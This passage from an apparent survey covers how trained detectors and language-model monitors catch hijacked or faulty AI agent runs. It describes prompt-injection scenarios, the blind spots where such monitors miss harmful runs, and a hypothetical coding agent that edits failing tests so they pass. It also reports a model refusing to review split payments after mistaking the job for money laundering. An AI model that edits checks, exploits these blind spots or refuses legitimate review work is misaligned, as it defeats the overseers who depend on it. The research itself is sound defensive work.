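where tⱼ is the tool just called and the others are the three before it. The agent may move from one state to the next only if a normal run did so. Praetor also discards states with fewer than three recorded onward steps, because they provide too little data to set reliable limits.

Every permitted step has limits on the call's arguments. A number must lie within the range seen before, extended by 5% at each end. A value from a fixed set of options must match an earlier one exactly. Free text must be close in meaning to earlier text, as measured by a small embedding model, which turns text into numbers that can be compared. For sensitive arguments such as file paths, the operator can require an exact match.

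Dang describes a support agent that normally reads a ticket, writes a summary and sends an email. If a planted instruction makes it skip the summary and email an attacker, Praetor blocks the email because no normal run went straight from reading a ticket to sending an email. The hijacked sales agent calls its usual tools in the usual order, so only the limit on the recipient could stop it.

Including more earlier tools in each state can stop more attacks, but it can also block more legitimate work. Dang tested attacks that began with three normal steps and ended with a malicious one. All of them succeeded when states included only one earlier tool, 45% succeeded with two, and none succeeded with three. Longer histories split the normal runs into so many rare states that Praetor blocked more legitimate work. With three earlier tools, 2.0% of normal tasks failed, compared with 7.1% with five.

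Praetor cut the success rate of attacks from 79.0% without protection to 2.2% in three structured jobs (customer service, operating-system automation and database administration). Attacks succeeded more often against more open-ended agents, at 8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research agent. Some attacks were easy to recognise because the normal runs and the attacks came from different benchmarks. In customer service, 42% of the attempts at multi-step data theft ended with a call to a tool that never appeared in the normal runs, so a simple list of permitted tools would have stopped them too.

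### Agent-Sentry's three layers

*Agent-Sentry* combines a learned profile with the source tracking from the previous section. For each argument, it records where the value came from and whether the agent copied it, derived it or made it up. These records form a provenance graph linking the user's request and each tool result to the later calls that used them. Each action then goes through up to three layers.

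1. A structural classifier allows the call, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. It considers the preceding calls and the sources of the arguments, but doesn't interpret the text the agent has read.
2. An allowlist deals with ambiguous calls. It contains sensitive values from earlier normal runs, such as recipients and account numbers. A familiar value passes only if it also comes from a trusted source.
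3. A language model judges whatever remains. It receives the user's request, the proposed call and short excerpts from any untrusted sources, and decides whether the call serves the request.

One of the test agents has a contact named Lily White. Some users ask the agent to email her, and some attackers also try to make it email her. A list of approved addresses would have to allow both emails or block both. Agent-Sentry sends the call to the language model if Lily's address came from untrusted text. If the user only asked to delete a calendar event, the model can detect that the user didn't request an email.

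The first layer has two versions, and both need attacked runs, with each call labelled as malicious or not, as well as normal ones. One version trains a set of decision trees on 17 features, such as the number of sensitive arguments from untrusted sources. The other starts with 11 hand-written checks, most of which look for departures from normal runs. It then searches the labelled runs for combinations of results that occur only in normal calls or only in malicious ones. If a new call matches none of these combinations, this version allows it, contrary to the principle that anything unfamiliar deserves suspicion. The second layer, the allowlist, relies solely on normal runs.

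Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent to report the sources of its arguments, using instructions and extra fields added to the agent's tools. The record therefore comes from the same model that an injection may have redirected. Some checks reduce this risk. For example, Agent-Sentry verifies that a value supposedly copied from a trusted source appears there, and searches earlier untrusted results for the same value. The paper acknowledges that, even with these checks, the method still depends on the agent's account.

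In tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that includes shopping and GitHub agents, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of normal runs. But the researchers tested the rule-based version on the same runs it had learned from, to match rival systems whose policies already encode the benchmark's tools and data. The other rows in the table use runs that the classifier had not seen, so they are better estimates of its accuracy on new runs.

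| Learned from | Tested on | First layer | Attacks blocked | Normal runs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | The same runs | Rules | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Held-out runs | Rules | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, plus a tenth of Agent-Sentry's own benchmark | Held-out AgentDojo and AgentDyn runs | Decision trees | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| Agent-Sentry's own benchmark | Held-out runs | Rules | 95.3% | 89.3% |
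| Agent-Sentry's own benchmark | Held-out runs | Decision trees | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Agent-Sentry's own benchmark | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Rules | 95.0% | 79.1% |
| Agent-Sentry's own benchmark | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Decision trees | 90.9% | 64.4% |

The decision trees did poorly on AgentDojo and AgentDyn partly because these had only 126 normal runs across seven agents. Agent-Sentry's own benchmark has 3,299, and the trees beat the rules there. The language model also performed well by itself on that benchmark, blocking 95.4% of attacks and allowing 98.0% of normal runs. The learned layers mainly helped by reducing the share of decisions that needed the model to 3.1%. They also made the system less dependent on a carefully tuned prompt. With a plainer prompt, the model's scores when used alone dropped to 82% or lower.

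### When the work changes

The last two rows of the table show what happens when legitimate runs differ from earlier ones. The agents and tools were the same in both collections, but the users' requests differed. Users in Agent-Sentry's own benchmark typically state at least one important detail, such as the account to pay, while AgentDojo's users often refer the agent to a file for all of them, as in "read 'payments.txt' and pay the bill". Every sensitive value then comes from untrusted text, much as it would in an injection. Some of the tool sequences were also new. Together, these differences led the decision-tree version to stop more than a third of normal runs, including over half of the shopping agent's.

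Dang tested a more drastic change by replacing 20% of an agent's tools at random. With the old profile, the share of normal tasks that failed rose from 2.0% to 24.0%. A person then approved 350 of the new sequences, and updating the profile brought the failure rate down to 3.8%. Dang puts the labour at 8.75 hours, or a minute and a half per sequence. That is manageable if tools change once or twice a year, but it leaves little time to judge an unfamiliar sequence, and any bad one that the reviewer approves becomes part of the profile. The test used only normal traffic, as Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) point out in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, so it doesn't show whether the updated profile would still stop attacks. Their audit of eleven evaluations lists no test of changed conditions for TraceAegis.

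Collecting more normal runs helps with legitimate tasks that are rare. When Dang increased the collection from 500 runs to 5,000, failures of normal tasks fell to 0.2%, while the attack success rate stayed low at 2.6%. But even a very large collection cannot include a job the agent has never done.

The people who run the agent also have to interpret each alarm, because an unusual run is not necessarily a bad one. In the purchasing test, the researchers produced some of the abnormal runs by telling the agent to send the equipment division a request for a service. TraceAegis was right to flag these runs as unusual, but the agent was following its user's mistaken instruction.

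### Bad runs that look ordinary

Comparison with earlier runs can also miss misbehaviour that fits the normal profile. In the purchasing test, TraceAegis caught all 150 runs with a new sequence of tools, whichever of the five language models it used. Of the 150 runs with a familiar sequence but the wrong content, it missed 20 with the best models and 86 with the weakest. In the clinic test, it missed at most 13 of the corresponding runs. Training teaches language models that back pain is no reason to see a psychiatrist, but it probably teaches them less about a company's purchasing rules.

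Limits on arguments catch some of these cases. Dang attached 1,000 attempts at data theft to the beginnings of normal runs. Only 14 followed a permitted sequence of tools, and the limits on arguments stopped all 14. With so few cases, the true success rate of attempts that follow a permitted sequence could still be as high as 23%. Praetor also has to permit loops, because agents legitimately repeat a search or retry a failed call, so an agent could read a hundred support tickets in a row without leaving the profile. Dang suggests separate limits on the number of calls.

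Some runs are abnormal only because they don't do what the user wanted. Suppose the user asks Agent-Sentry's payment agent to pay the bill in a file, and an attacker has replaced the bill with a convincing fake. The sequence of calls is normal, the new account number comes from the file the user named, and the text contains no suspicious instruction. According to the Agent-Sentry paper, even the system's final layer will not reliably stop this payment. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, treats behaviour that is abnormal only given the task's intent as a separate problem, for which researchers mostly use language models that read more of the context.

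Misbehaviour can also look normal because it was already in the runs used to define normal behaviour. Dang assumes these runs are free of misbehaviour and recommends producing them in a sandbox with made-up requests, away from live data that an attacker could influence. This makes contamination less likely, but made-up requests may miss the unusual tasks that real users bring, which are the ones that cause false alarms. TraceAegis is also vulnerable to contamination, because later runs can add to the relationships it learns between tools but cannot remove any. Its language model does drop unusual conditions when it merges rules, which may remove an isolated mistake but not a frequent one.

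A sandbox does not help if the agent itself regularly misbehaves. None of the three evaluations includes misbehaviour that an agent initiated. An agent that responds to a failed login by searching the disk for passwords would probably depart from its profile the first time it did this. But if a coding agent regularly edits failing tests to make them pass, and nobody has noticed, those edits are part of its normal behaviour. A detector can learn to flag them only if somebody first marks them as faulty.

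## Training a model to recognise faulty runs

If someone notices that the coding agent has been editing failing tests, they could label those runs as faulty, add runs in which the agent repaired the program properly, and train a model to tell the two apart.

This approach relies on faults showing in the order and content of an agent's steps. For example, paying a bill is normal unless the agent already paid it two steps earlier. A model trained on thousands of good and bad runs might learn such patterns without anyone writing rules for them. If the examples also mark the step that went wrong, the model can learn to find faulty steps in new runs.

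The main obstacle is that faulty runs are rare in practice and slow to label. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) cites a project in which experts took about 85 hours to find the decisive error in 184 failed runs, or nearly half an hour each. Most researchers therefore create faulty runs on purpose.

### TrajBench and TrajAD

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (February 2026), in *TrajAD*, built a collection of labelled runs called TrajBench. They began with AgentBank, a public collection of expert runs in reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and simulated physical tasks. A language model checked these runs for sound reasoning and kept 34,436 of 37,625. The researchers then made faulty versions in three steps:

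1. They picked a step, preferably from the middle of the run, and put a fault in it.
2. They had a strong language model write the rest of the run as if the agent had carried on from the fault.
3. They recorded the number of the altered step as the label.

In the sales report example, the fault could be a misspelt address in the send_email call. The completed run might then end with the agent telling the user that Priya has the summary. The researchers know where they put the error, so nobody has to search for it. The procedure produced 31,742 faulty runs, and TrajBench pairs each one with its original. Reviewers who checked a sample of 500 agreed with the type of fault in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

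TrajBench contains three types of fault in roughly equal numbers. In a task failure, the agent reasons wrongly, calls the wrong tool or supplies invalid arguments. In an inefficient run, it completes the task but repeats steps or takes unnecessary ones. In an unwarranted continuation, it carries on although the task is impossible or already finished. These are mostly failures of competence, and TrajBench does not cover planted instructions.

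The researchers built the detector, TrajAD, by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on 90% of TrajBench. TrajAD reads the task and the run, including the agent's written thoughts, then labels the run normal or anomalous and gives the number of the first faulty step, if there is one.

The table compares TrajAD with general-purpose models on the remaining 10%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for normal and faulty runs.

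| Model | Macro-F1 | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 30.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-4B without the extra training | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| TrajAD | 81.8% | 53.8% |

The last column probably exaggerates TrajAD's advantage. To score, a model had to give the exact step number and a description of the error that resembled the reference description. Liu and colleagues added the second condition because models could reach about 71.5% on the step number alone, often by guessing. But their comparison matches character strings, so a general-purpose model that correctly described the error in other words could fail, whereas TrajAD had learned the expected wording from thousands of examples.

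### Small trained models and large general ones

Liu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models of any size cannot locate errors, but the largest they tested has 8 billion parameters. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained 4-billion-parameter model of the same name with much stronger models. The trained model looks for security risks in finished runs and in calls that an agent is about to make.

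StepGuard's training data come in matched sets. A generator writes a run with one unsafe action, then rewrites it from that action onwards. In one version the agent declines the action, and in another it finds a safe way to continue. Each set also includes a separate harmless run that uses the same tools. Because the safe and unsafe versions begin identically, the model has to judge the action and can't rely on the topic or the tool. After the first stage of training, StepGuard flagged too many safe actions. A second stage partly corrected this by giving more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the model was judging less accurately.

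StepGuard averaged 83.0% accuracy on whole runs, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, by now an older model. On single steps it scored 84.8%, against 81.3% for GPT-5.4. An open-weight model with 397 billion parameters scored 82.1% on whole runs and 82.9% on single steps, while Qwen3-4B without the extra training scored 70.5% and 79.3%. Training can therefore make a small model as accurate as a much larger one, which makes checks cheaper. But these benchmarks measure only verdicts, so they don't show whether a large model could also match TrajAD at naming the faulty step.

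### Why the location matters

Liu and colleagues designed TrajAD to check a run every few steps. If it finds a faulty step, the system restores the state from just before that step and lets the agent try again. An agent that goes wrong at step 20 can then keep its first 19 steps, provided the detector identifies the right step. If it flags step 22 instead, the fault stays in the history and the agent continues to build on it. If it flags step 5, the agent repeats 15 good steps.

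The published experiments measure how well faults are detected and located in recorded runs, but not whether agents complete more tasks after a rollback. Some actions, such as sending the hijacked agent's email, also cannot be rolled back. An investigator who knew the faulty step would still know which file to distrust and which later actions to check.

Locating a fault also seems harder to learn than detecting one. In one test, the researchers trained a model without the simulated physical tasks and then tested it on them. Its macro-F1 was 83.1%, close to the 83.8% of a model trained on those tasks, but the share of correctly identified steps fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. The researchers used the same procedure to create the faults in the training and test tasks, so the test covers unfamiliar tasks but not unfamiliar kinds of fault.

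### Zavrak's session graph

Zavrak's detector represents each run as a graph. Every tool call is a node, and edges connect calls that follow one another or appear to share data.

The hijacked sales run has two nodes, read_file and send_email, with an edge between them because the calls are consecutive. The detector adds a data-flow edge if the email contains the first 50 characters of the file's text, or any of its first five words that has more than four characters. A report that begins with "Quarterly" would have a data-flow edge to any email containing that word. An honest summary for Priya might well contain it, so the normal and hijacked runs could have identical graphs. If the report is longer than 1,000 characters, the detector skips the text comparison and neither run gets a data-flow edge.

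The detector then has to rely on the text. A sentence encoder, a small embedding model like Praetor's, turns the arguments of each call into 384 numbers and the result into another 384. It reads only the first 512 characters of each. A planted line near the end of a long report would therefore not change the numbers for read_file, but an outside address early in the email's arguments would change those for send_email.

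A graph neural network combines each call's numbers with those of its neighbours, and does this twice. If h₁, …, hₙ are the resulting lists of numbers for the n calls, the detector summarises the run as

z = [mean(h₁, …, hₙ); max(h₁, …, hₙ)],

and a classifier turns z into a verdict. Zavrak also gave simpler classifiers the same kind of summary, computed directly from the encoder's numbers without a graph. The table shows results on RAS-Eval, the main collection, for tasks that were absent from the training data (random splits inflate the scores).

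| Classifier | Input | Uses the graph | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | Tool names, result lengths and argument fingerprints | Yes | 0.640 | – | – |
| GAT | Text | Yes | 0.891 | 83.2% | 17.8% |
| Simple neural network | Text | No | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| GraphSAGE | Text | Yes | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Logistic regression | Text | No | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
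| Random forest | Text | No | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| XGBoost | Text | No | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |

GraphSAGE and GAT are graph neural networks. Random forest and XGBoost are tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the numbers.

### What the graph adds

An average and a maximum stay the same if the calls are shuffled, so XGBoost had no information about the order of the calls. It still reached 0.975 and beat every graph network in the test. On this collection, the content of the calls was enough to find most attacks, and the graph added little.

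That is stronger evidence against this particular graph than against the importance of order. The graph's edges have no direction, so it cannot distinguish reading a file before sending an email from reading it afterwards. The attacks also mainly change the content of calls. Zavrak suggests that richer graphs, such as ones that include timing or dependencies between tools, might contribute more.

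The high scores for text may also reflect differences in which model wrote it. All the attacks in RAS-Eval target one model, glm-4-flash, while the normal runs come from eight models, so a classifier could learn glm-4-flash's style along with the signs of an attack. Zavrak found that tool names and lengths did not identify the model, but could not rule out that the text did.

Results were considerably worse on ATBench, a collection with shorter runs and subtler attacks. GraphSAGE had an AUROC of 0.762, and the best tree ensemble had 0.784. Small changes were hard to detect in RAS-Eval too. In one test, GraphSAGE caught 87% of the attacks that altered both arguments and results, but only 37% (21 of 57) of those that altered arguments alone. Swapping one file path for another barely changes the encoder's output.

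Zavrak also tested a GAT classifier with a tenth of the labels, and it reached an AUROC of 0.80 on RAS-Eval, compared with 0.94 with all of them. Training first on unlabelled normal runs did not reduce the need for labels.

### DriftNet

In *DriftNet* (2026), Pinjari and Saint-Germain train a small model to label every step of a run. It marks a step as benign, as the point where a planted instruction entered, as hijacked, or as containing an instruction that the agent resisted. A second output gives a verdict on the whole run. An operator can then see which source to distrust and which actions to undo, and can ignore attacks that failed.

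The training data are Pinjari and Saint-Germain's AgentDrift collection, which has 12,536 artificial runs with a label on each of their 71,024 steps. In 5,536 runs, the agent obeys a planted instruction, sometimes after a delay or for only a step or two. In another 1,500, the agent resists one, and a further 1,500 are legitimate runs that look suspicious, such as one with a genuine security warning.

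DriftNet uses a fixed sentence encoder to turn each step into numbers, and adds four facts about the step's arguments, such as whether they contain an email address outside the user's known contacts. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, then processes the whole sequence. DriftNet has fewer than two million trainable parameters, about two thousand times fewer than TrajAD has in total.

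On 1,722 runs from tasks absent from the training data, DriftNet flagged 98.5% of the hijacked runs and 1.5% of the others, for an F1 of 98.3%. It found the exact point of entry in 98.7% of the hijacked runs and flagged none of the 218 runs in which the agent resisted. A simple classifier that used features such as suspicious keywords and the number of outside recipients caught 57.9% of the hijacked runs. Of the hijacked runs in which the agent obeyed for a step or two and then recovered, the classifier caught 11.1% and DriftNet caught 98.6%.

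Pinjari and Saint-Germain credit this gain to reading the steps in sequence. But the simple classifier had neither the sequence nor the encoder's numbers, and Zavrak's results suggest that the text alone could account for much of the difference.

The scores also partly reflect how the data were made. One language model wrote all the runs, and the names of the fictional user and company in a run predict with 86.9% accuracy whether it was hijacked. Those names appear in the text DriftNet receives. They do not explain its success at locating the planted instruction, since they are the same throughout a run. Still, a reimplementation by Abbasi and colleagues did no better than chance on AgentDojo.

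### Trajectory Guard and Skynet

Two other detectors learn mainly from good runs, supplemented with artificial faults. Advani (2026) describes the first, Trajectory Guard, as a neural network, and Abbasi and colleagues classify it as one too. The objection that it cannot generalise beyond rules written in advance therefore does not apply, although Zavrak classifies it as a set of fixed rules.

Trajectory Guard is a recurrent autoencoder that reads a run step by step, compresses it into 128 numbers and reconstructs the steps from them. A poor reconstruction suggests an incoherent run. The network also compresses the task description, and learns to place the result closer to the compressed run for that task than to those for other tasks. The training loss is a penalty for mismatches between tasks and runs plus half the reconstruction loss.

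Advani trained the network on 5,752 good runs, then set the alarm threshold using runs into which GPT-5 had inserted one to three bad steps, so Trajectory Guard still needs some faulty examples. On two collections with faults of this kind, its F1 was 88% and 94%, and a check took 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor. F1 fell from 96% for runs of two to five steps to 87% for those of eleven or more, because the network compresses every run into 128 numbers, whatever its length. On two outside collections it caught 86% and 92% of the faulty runs, but those collections contained no normal runs, so the test couldn't measure false alarms.

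Advani also tried standard anomaly detectors on the average of each run's step embeddings. The best had an F1 of only 69%, because averaging dilutes the effect of a bad step. Zavrak's tree ensembles did well with averages and maximums, but they were trained on labelled attacks, and those attacks often changed more of the run. Such summaries may therefore still be useful for a detector trained on labelled examples, even when an unsupervised detector can't find the fault from them.

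Skynet, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skynet*, designed for teams of agents, needs no faulty runs from outside. It builds a graph of each run and turns it into numbers with two encoders. One takes in what each step was, such as its tool and whether it succeeded, and the other takes in how the steps depend on one another. During training, Skynet makes slightly broken copies of normal runs, for example by extending a retry loop or taking data from an unusual source, and learns to separate them from the originals. It then sorts the normal runs into 150 clusters. The score of a new run G is

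S(G) = minₖ ‖z(G) − cₖ‖²,

where z(G) is the run's list of numbers and cₖ is the centre of cluster k. A run far from every cluster raises an alarm.

Skynet wrongly flagged five of 562 normal runs (0.89%). It caught every faulty run in two collections and 82.7% of those in ATBench, including 74% of the indirect prompt injections. Using a single centre for all normal runs instead of clusters reduced recall across the three collections from 94.8% to 65.6%.

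But the normal runs came from a different source, which covers simulated households, science experiments and online shopping, so Skynet may partly have learned to tell one collection from another. When Zavrak tested GraphSAGE on ATBench, using ATBench's own safe runs as the normal ones, it had a recall of 64% and a false-positive rate of 26%. Skynet and GraphSAGE are different detectors, so the comparison is only suggestive.

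Skynet's evidence for the value of graphs is also weak. Removing the dependency encoder lowered recall from 94.8% to 90.6%, but the complete system's recall on the same data was only 89.4% in the main experiment. The difference between experiments was therefore larger than the effect of removing the encoder. The remaining encoder also used the graph, so the system was never tested without one in this experiment.

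### What each detector needs

| Detector | Training examples | What runs at each check | Names the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajAD | Good and faulty runs, with the faulty step marked | A language model with 4 billion parameters | Yes |
| StepGuard | Matched safe and unsafe runs, with every action labelled | A language model with 4 billion parameters | Yes |
| Zavrak's tree ensembles | Normal and attacked runs | A small text encoder and the trees | No |
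| DriftNet | Runs with every step labelled | A small text encoder and a small transformer | Yes |
| Trajectory Guard | Good runs, and some faulty ones to set the threshold | A small text encoder and a recurrent network | No |
| Skynet | Normal runs | Two graph encoders | No |

None of these detectors needs model internals, though DriftNet does need a list of the user's contacts. TrajAD is small, so its inference calls cost much less than calls to a large general model. The tree ensembles make no such calls, and a company can store the encoder's output for recurring tool calls.

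TrajAD and DriftNet were both trained on runs that include the agent's written thoughts, which customers of closed models do not get in full. Leaving out the thoughts may not matter much for DriftNet. Abbasi and colleagues trained a reimplementation of DriftNet without them and got an F1 of 97.3%, one point below the published figure.

Companies could use TrajBench's procedure to make faulty versions of their own agents' runs instead of waiting for real failures. They would still have to decide which faults to make. TrajBench's three types do not include editing a project's tests to make them pass, and AgentDrift covers only misbehaviour that follows a planted instruction. To catch the coding agent, its operator would have to supply examples of test editing.

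## Having another language model review the actions

A capable language model can recognise test editing without labelled examples. Given the request "fix the program" and a call that changes the expected value in a failing test, it can infer that the test will now pass but the program will still be broken. The same model could review the actions of a clinic's agent or a purchasing agent, including calls to tools it has never encountered, as long as the tools' names and arguments make clear what they do.

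The argument for monitors is that they can understand whether an action serves the user's request. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a cooking assistant whose user asks for recipe suggestions. Searching for healthy vegetarian dinners serves this request, but querying the user's medical records does not, though it might be sensible if she had asked for recipes that suit her allergies. A list of permitted tools cannot capture this difference, and a trained classifier would need examples of both situations. A monitor needs no labelled scenarios or access to model internals, but each check takes at least one inference call.

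### AlignmentCheck

AlignmentCheck is a monitor from Meta that consists of a prompt for a general language model. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as part of an open-source set of defences for agents. The set also includes PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that screens incoming text for attacks, and CodeShield, which looks for security flaws in generated code. The paper called AlignmentCheck "still experimental", although Meta was already using LlamaFirewall in production.

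The prompt includes a few worked examples, followed by the user's request and the agent's actions so far. It gives the tool name and arguments for each action but, like Anthropic's classifier, omits the tool results. It also has a field for the agent's written thoughts, which Abbasi and colleagues left empty in their tests. After every step, the reviewing model decides whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. It writes an observation about what the agent did, a short piece of reasoning, and a conclusion of true or false.

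For the sales report, the monitor would receive the request, the read_file call with its path, and then the send_email call. It should answer "false" for an email to Priya containing a summary and "true" for one to an outside address containing the full report. The monitor never reads the planted line, so the line cannot redirect it directly. But if a user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a file, the monitor does not receive those instructions either, so it cannot check whether they call for a payment the agent makes.

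Meta's *Alignment Check Scanner Tutorial* includes a run in which an agent books an appointment and sends a confirmation email, as requested, but then tries to attach a malicious file. The monitor classifies the earlier actions as consistent with the request and the attachment as inconsistent, and the software flags the run for human review.

DeepLearning.AI's *Cybersecurity for Agents* summarises Meta's own results, for which AlignmentCheck used Llama 4 Maverick. AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.5%, but nobody outside Meta can check this because the dataset is private. On AgentDojo, LlamaFirewall reduced the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.7%, but this is for the whole system, including PromptGuard 2, so it does not show how much AlignmentCheck contributed. Abbasi and colleagues' independent test supports the general idea, since AlignmentCheck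 ranked AgentDojo runs far better than detectors trained on another benchmark did. Many of its alarms could still be false where attacks are rare.

### Harm spread over several steps

A monitor that judges each action by itself can approve every step of a harmful run. *SafetyDrift* (2026) defines the problem as a run in which every action is safe given its immediate context, but the run as a whole violates a safety rule. Its example is an agent that reads an internal document containing credentials and then sends an email. Both actions are routine, but together they can leak the credentials.

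AlignmentCheck is less exposed to this problem because it receives the earlier calls along with the latest one. But it does not receive the document's text, so it can tell that the document held credentials only if the credentials appear in the email or another argument.

Monitors can avoid the problem by reading the whole trace at once or by updating a record after each step. The table compares the options for a 20-step run.

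| What the monitor reads | Inference calls | Can it stop an action? | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action with the request | 20 | Yes | Harm that depends on earlier steps |
| The whole trace, once | 1 | No | A single bad action in a long record |
| Each action with a running record | About 21 | Yes | Facts that never entered the record |

Reviewing the trace once, after the run has finished, takes little compute but comes too late to stop an action. Reviewing it after every step would solve this, but *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) points out that the monitor would have to reread all the earlier steps each time. Over a 20-step run, it would process 210 steps' worth of text, unless the system could reuse some of the earlier computation.

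A monitor that reads everything can still miss the important part. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests language models that judge long computer-use runs, finds that a judge may confirm that the requested output exists but overlook the one action that makes the run unacceptable. For example, the cooking assistant might suggest good recipes but also switch on the device's microphone to record the room. A monitor that judges only the run as a whole could pass it, because the run accomplishes the task.

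*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* (2025) tested how well general models combine evidence from several steps. The researchers wrote 50 harmful tasks, such as fraud and harassment, and divided each into subtasks that looked harmless. The best monitors distinguished malicious from benign intentions with up to 86% accuracy, but monitors were considerably worse at judging the subtasks than the original harmful instruction. AlignmentCheck treats the user's request as the standard of good behaviour, but the monitors in this study could not, because the user was the one with bad intentions.

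### RGE's running record

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents RGE, a monitor that keeps a running record of the agent's role, goal and evidence. It is meant to detect agents that drift away from a task through steps that each look reasonable, such as an agent that finishes a requested fix and then reviews the rest of the system's configuration.

Before the run starts, a language model turns the user's request into a list of things that have to happen, with the evidence that would confirm each one. For the sales report, the agent might have to find the report, summarise it and email Priya, with the mail server's confirmation as evidence for the last item. After each step, one inference call fills in a fixed set of fields, including whether the action fits the agent's role, which item it advances and what supports it. RGE ticks off an item only if the step meets fixed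 criteria, so an agent cannot complete an item just by reporting that it has.

Ordinary code does the rest. It converts the fields into three numbers between 0 and 1, where rₜ, gₜ and eₜ measure how far step t departs from the authorised role, goal and evidence. It then calculates

uₜ = αᵣrₜ + α_g gₜ + αₑeₜ + λφₜ and sₜ = γsₜ₋₁ + uₜ.

The three α weights add up to 1. The term φₜ is zero unless all three departures exceed 0.40, so it raises the score when the agent is moderately off course in every respect. Small departures add up in the running total sₜ, and γ determines how much of the previous total carries over. If γ were 0.8, for instance, a steady departure of 0.2 per step would push the total towards 1. RGE raises an alarm if either uₜ or sₜ crosses its threshold, or if certain combinations of fields require intervention. Because the calculation is fixed, an investigator can replay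 it to find which steps and which of the three measures caused an alarm.

He, Wang and Zhang tested RGE on 248 runs of desktop, financial and clinical tasks. In 81 of these, the agent started normally and drifted away from the task at a known step. When GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B filled in the fields, RGE detected drift with an F1 above 93% on all three kinds of task, and raised no alarm in at least 95.8% of the normal runs. The test had only 80 normal runs across the three kinds of task, so one false alarm can change the rate for one kind by about four percentage points.

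In another 87 runs, the fault was subtler. Every step seemed consistent with the task, but the agent left a requirement unmet, relied on weak evidence or kept going after it had finished. RGE's F1 on these runs ranged from 0% to 98.4% across tasks and models, with a median of 18.2%. It did best on desktop tasks, where the screen shows when a job is complete. In the financial and clinical tasks, the agent mostly read and reasoned, and careful checking was hard to tell from pointless checking.

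The researchers compared RGE with monitors that read one step, three steps or the full trace. All three had an F1 near zero on the subtler faults, so more context alone did not help. Another system, MAS-Shield, caught many of these faults but raised false alarms on all but 3.4% of normal runs. These other systems were designed to find safety risks, and the researchers ran them with their default settings, while RGE was designed for the faults in the test. The comparison shows that a monitor needs to look for the right faults as well as read enough of the trace, but it does not establish that keeping a running record works better than reading the full trace when both monitors look for the same faults.

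A separate check gives better evidence that RGE uses the request. The researchers paired each unchanged run with a request from a different task. The mismatched pairs almost always scored higher, with AUROCs between 0.962 and 0.999 when Qwen3.5-9B filled in the fields. The runs averaged only about eight steps, so the tests do not show how well the record works over hundreds of steps.

### Ledgers for long traces

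Long traces cause trouble even when all the evidence is in them. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested monitors on an agent that reads a user's emails to find out how much she owes her friends, then makes the payments. They lengthened the runs with irrelevant email and file searches, up to more than 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and inserted one of four violations:

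- a payment to a misspelt address;
- a payment to the wrong person for a role, such as Olivia when a file names Jake as the logistics lead;
- a large prohibited payment split into three smaller ones;
- a payment from a budget category that the user had ruled out.

Each faulty run had a harmless counterpart. The monitor gave every run a suspicion score from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured the suspicion gap,

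Δ = mean score of faulty runs − mean score of harmless runs.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an ordinary monitor, the gap nearly disappeared in the longest runs. In runs of more than 30,000 tokens, ordinary monitors sometimes scored the harmless runs higher than the faulty ones.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is ledger-based monitoring, which separates recording facts from judging them. One model, given neutral instructions, reads the full trace and writes a ledger, a short structured list of relevant facts such as the recipient and amount of each payment. A second model receives only the ledger, compares the facts with safety rules and gives the suspicion score. It can compare three payments that are next to each other in the ledger, even if thousands of tokens separated them in the trace. With ledgers, Sonnet 4.5's gap stayed above 1.5 for most of the violations in the longest runs.

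Separation also prevented unexpected refusals. When asked to judge the split payments, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in every run of up to 40,000 tokens and in at least 80% of longer ones, apparently because it mistook the question for a request to help with money laundering. The neutral instructions for writing a ledger did not trigger these refusals. But the judge sometimes gave split payments low scores because the ledger listed them as unremarkable facts. The weakest model, Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder violations.

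The instructions probably account for some of the improvement. Yang and colleagues wrote a different ledger prompt for each of the four violations, specifying what kind of fact the first model should look for. The ordinary monitor had one general prompt, which also included an instruction that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious. That instruction could have made it less likely to flag a payment from the wrong budget category, the one violation for which ledgers helped all seven models tested. A company that doesn't know in advance what will go wrong cannot write such specific prompts.

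Two other designs record facts without requiring the violation to be known in advance. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) describes ledgers that a model writes once per trace, before it has any policy to check. An auditor can then check the same ledger against many policies, including ones written later, without rereading the trace. The ledger has to be broad enough to contain the facts needed to check those policies.

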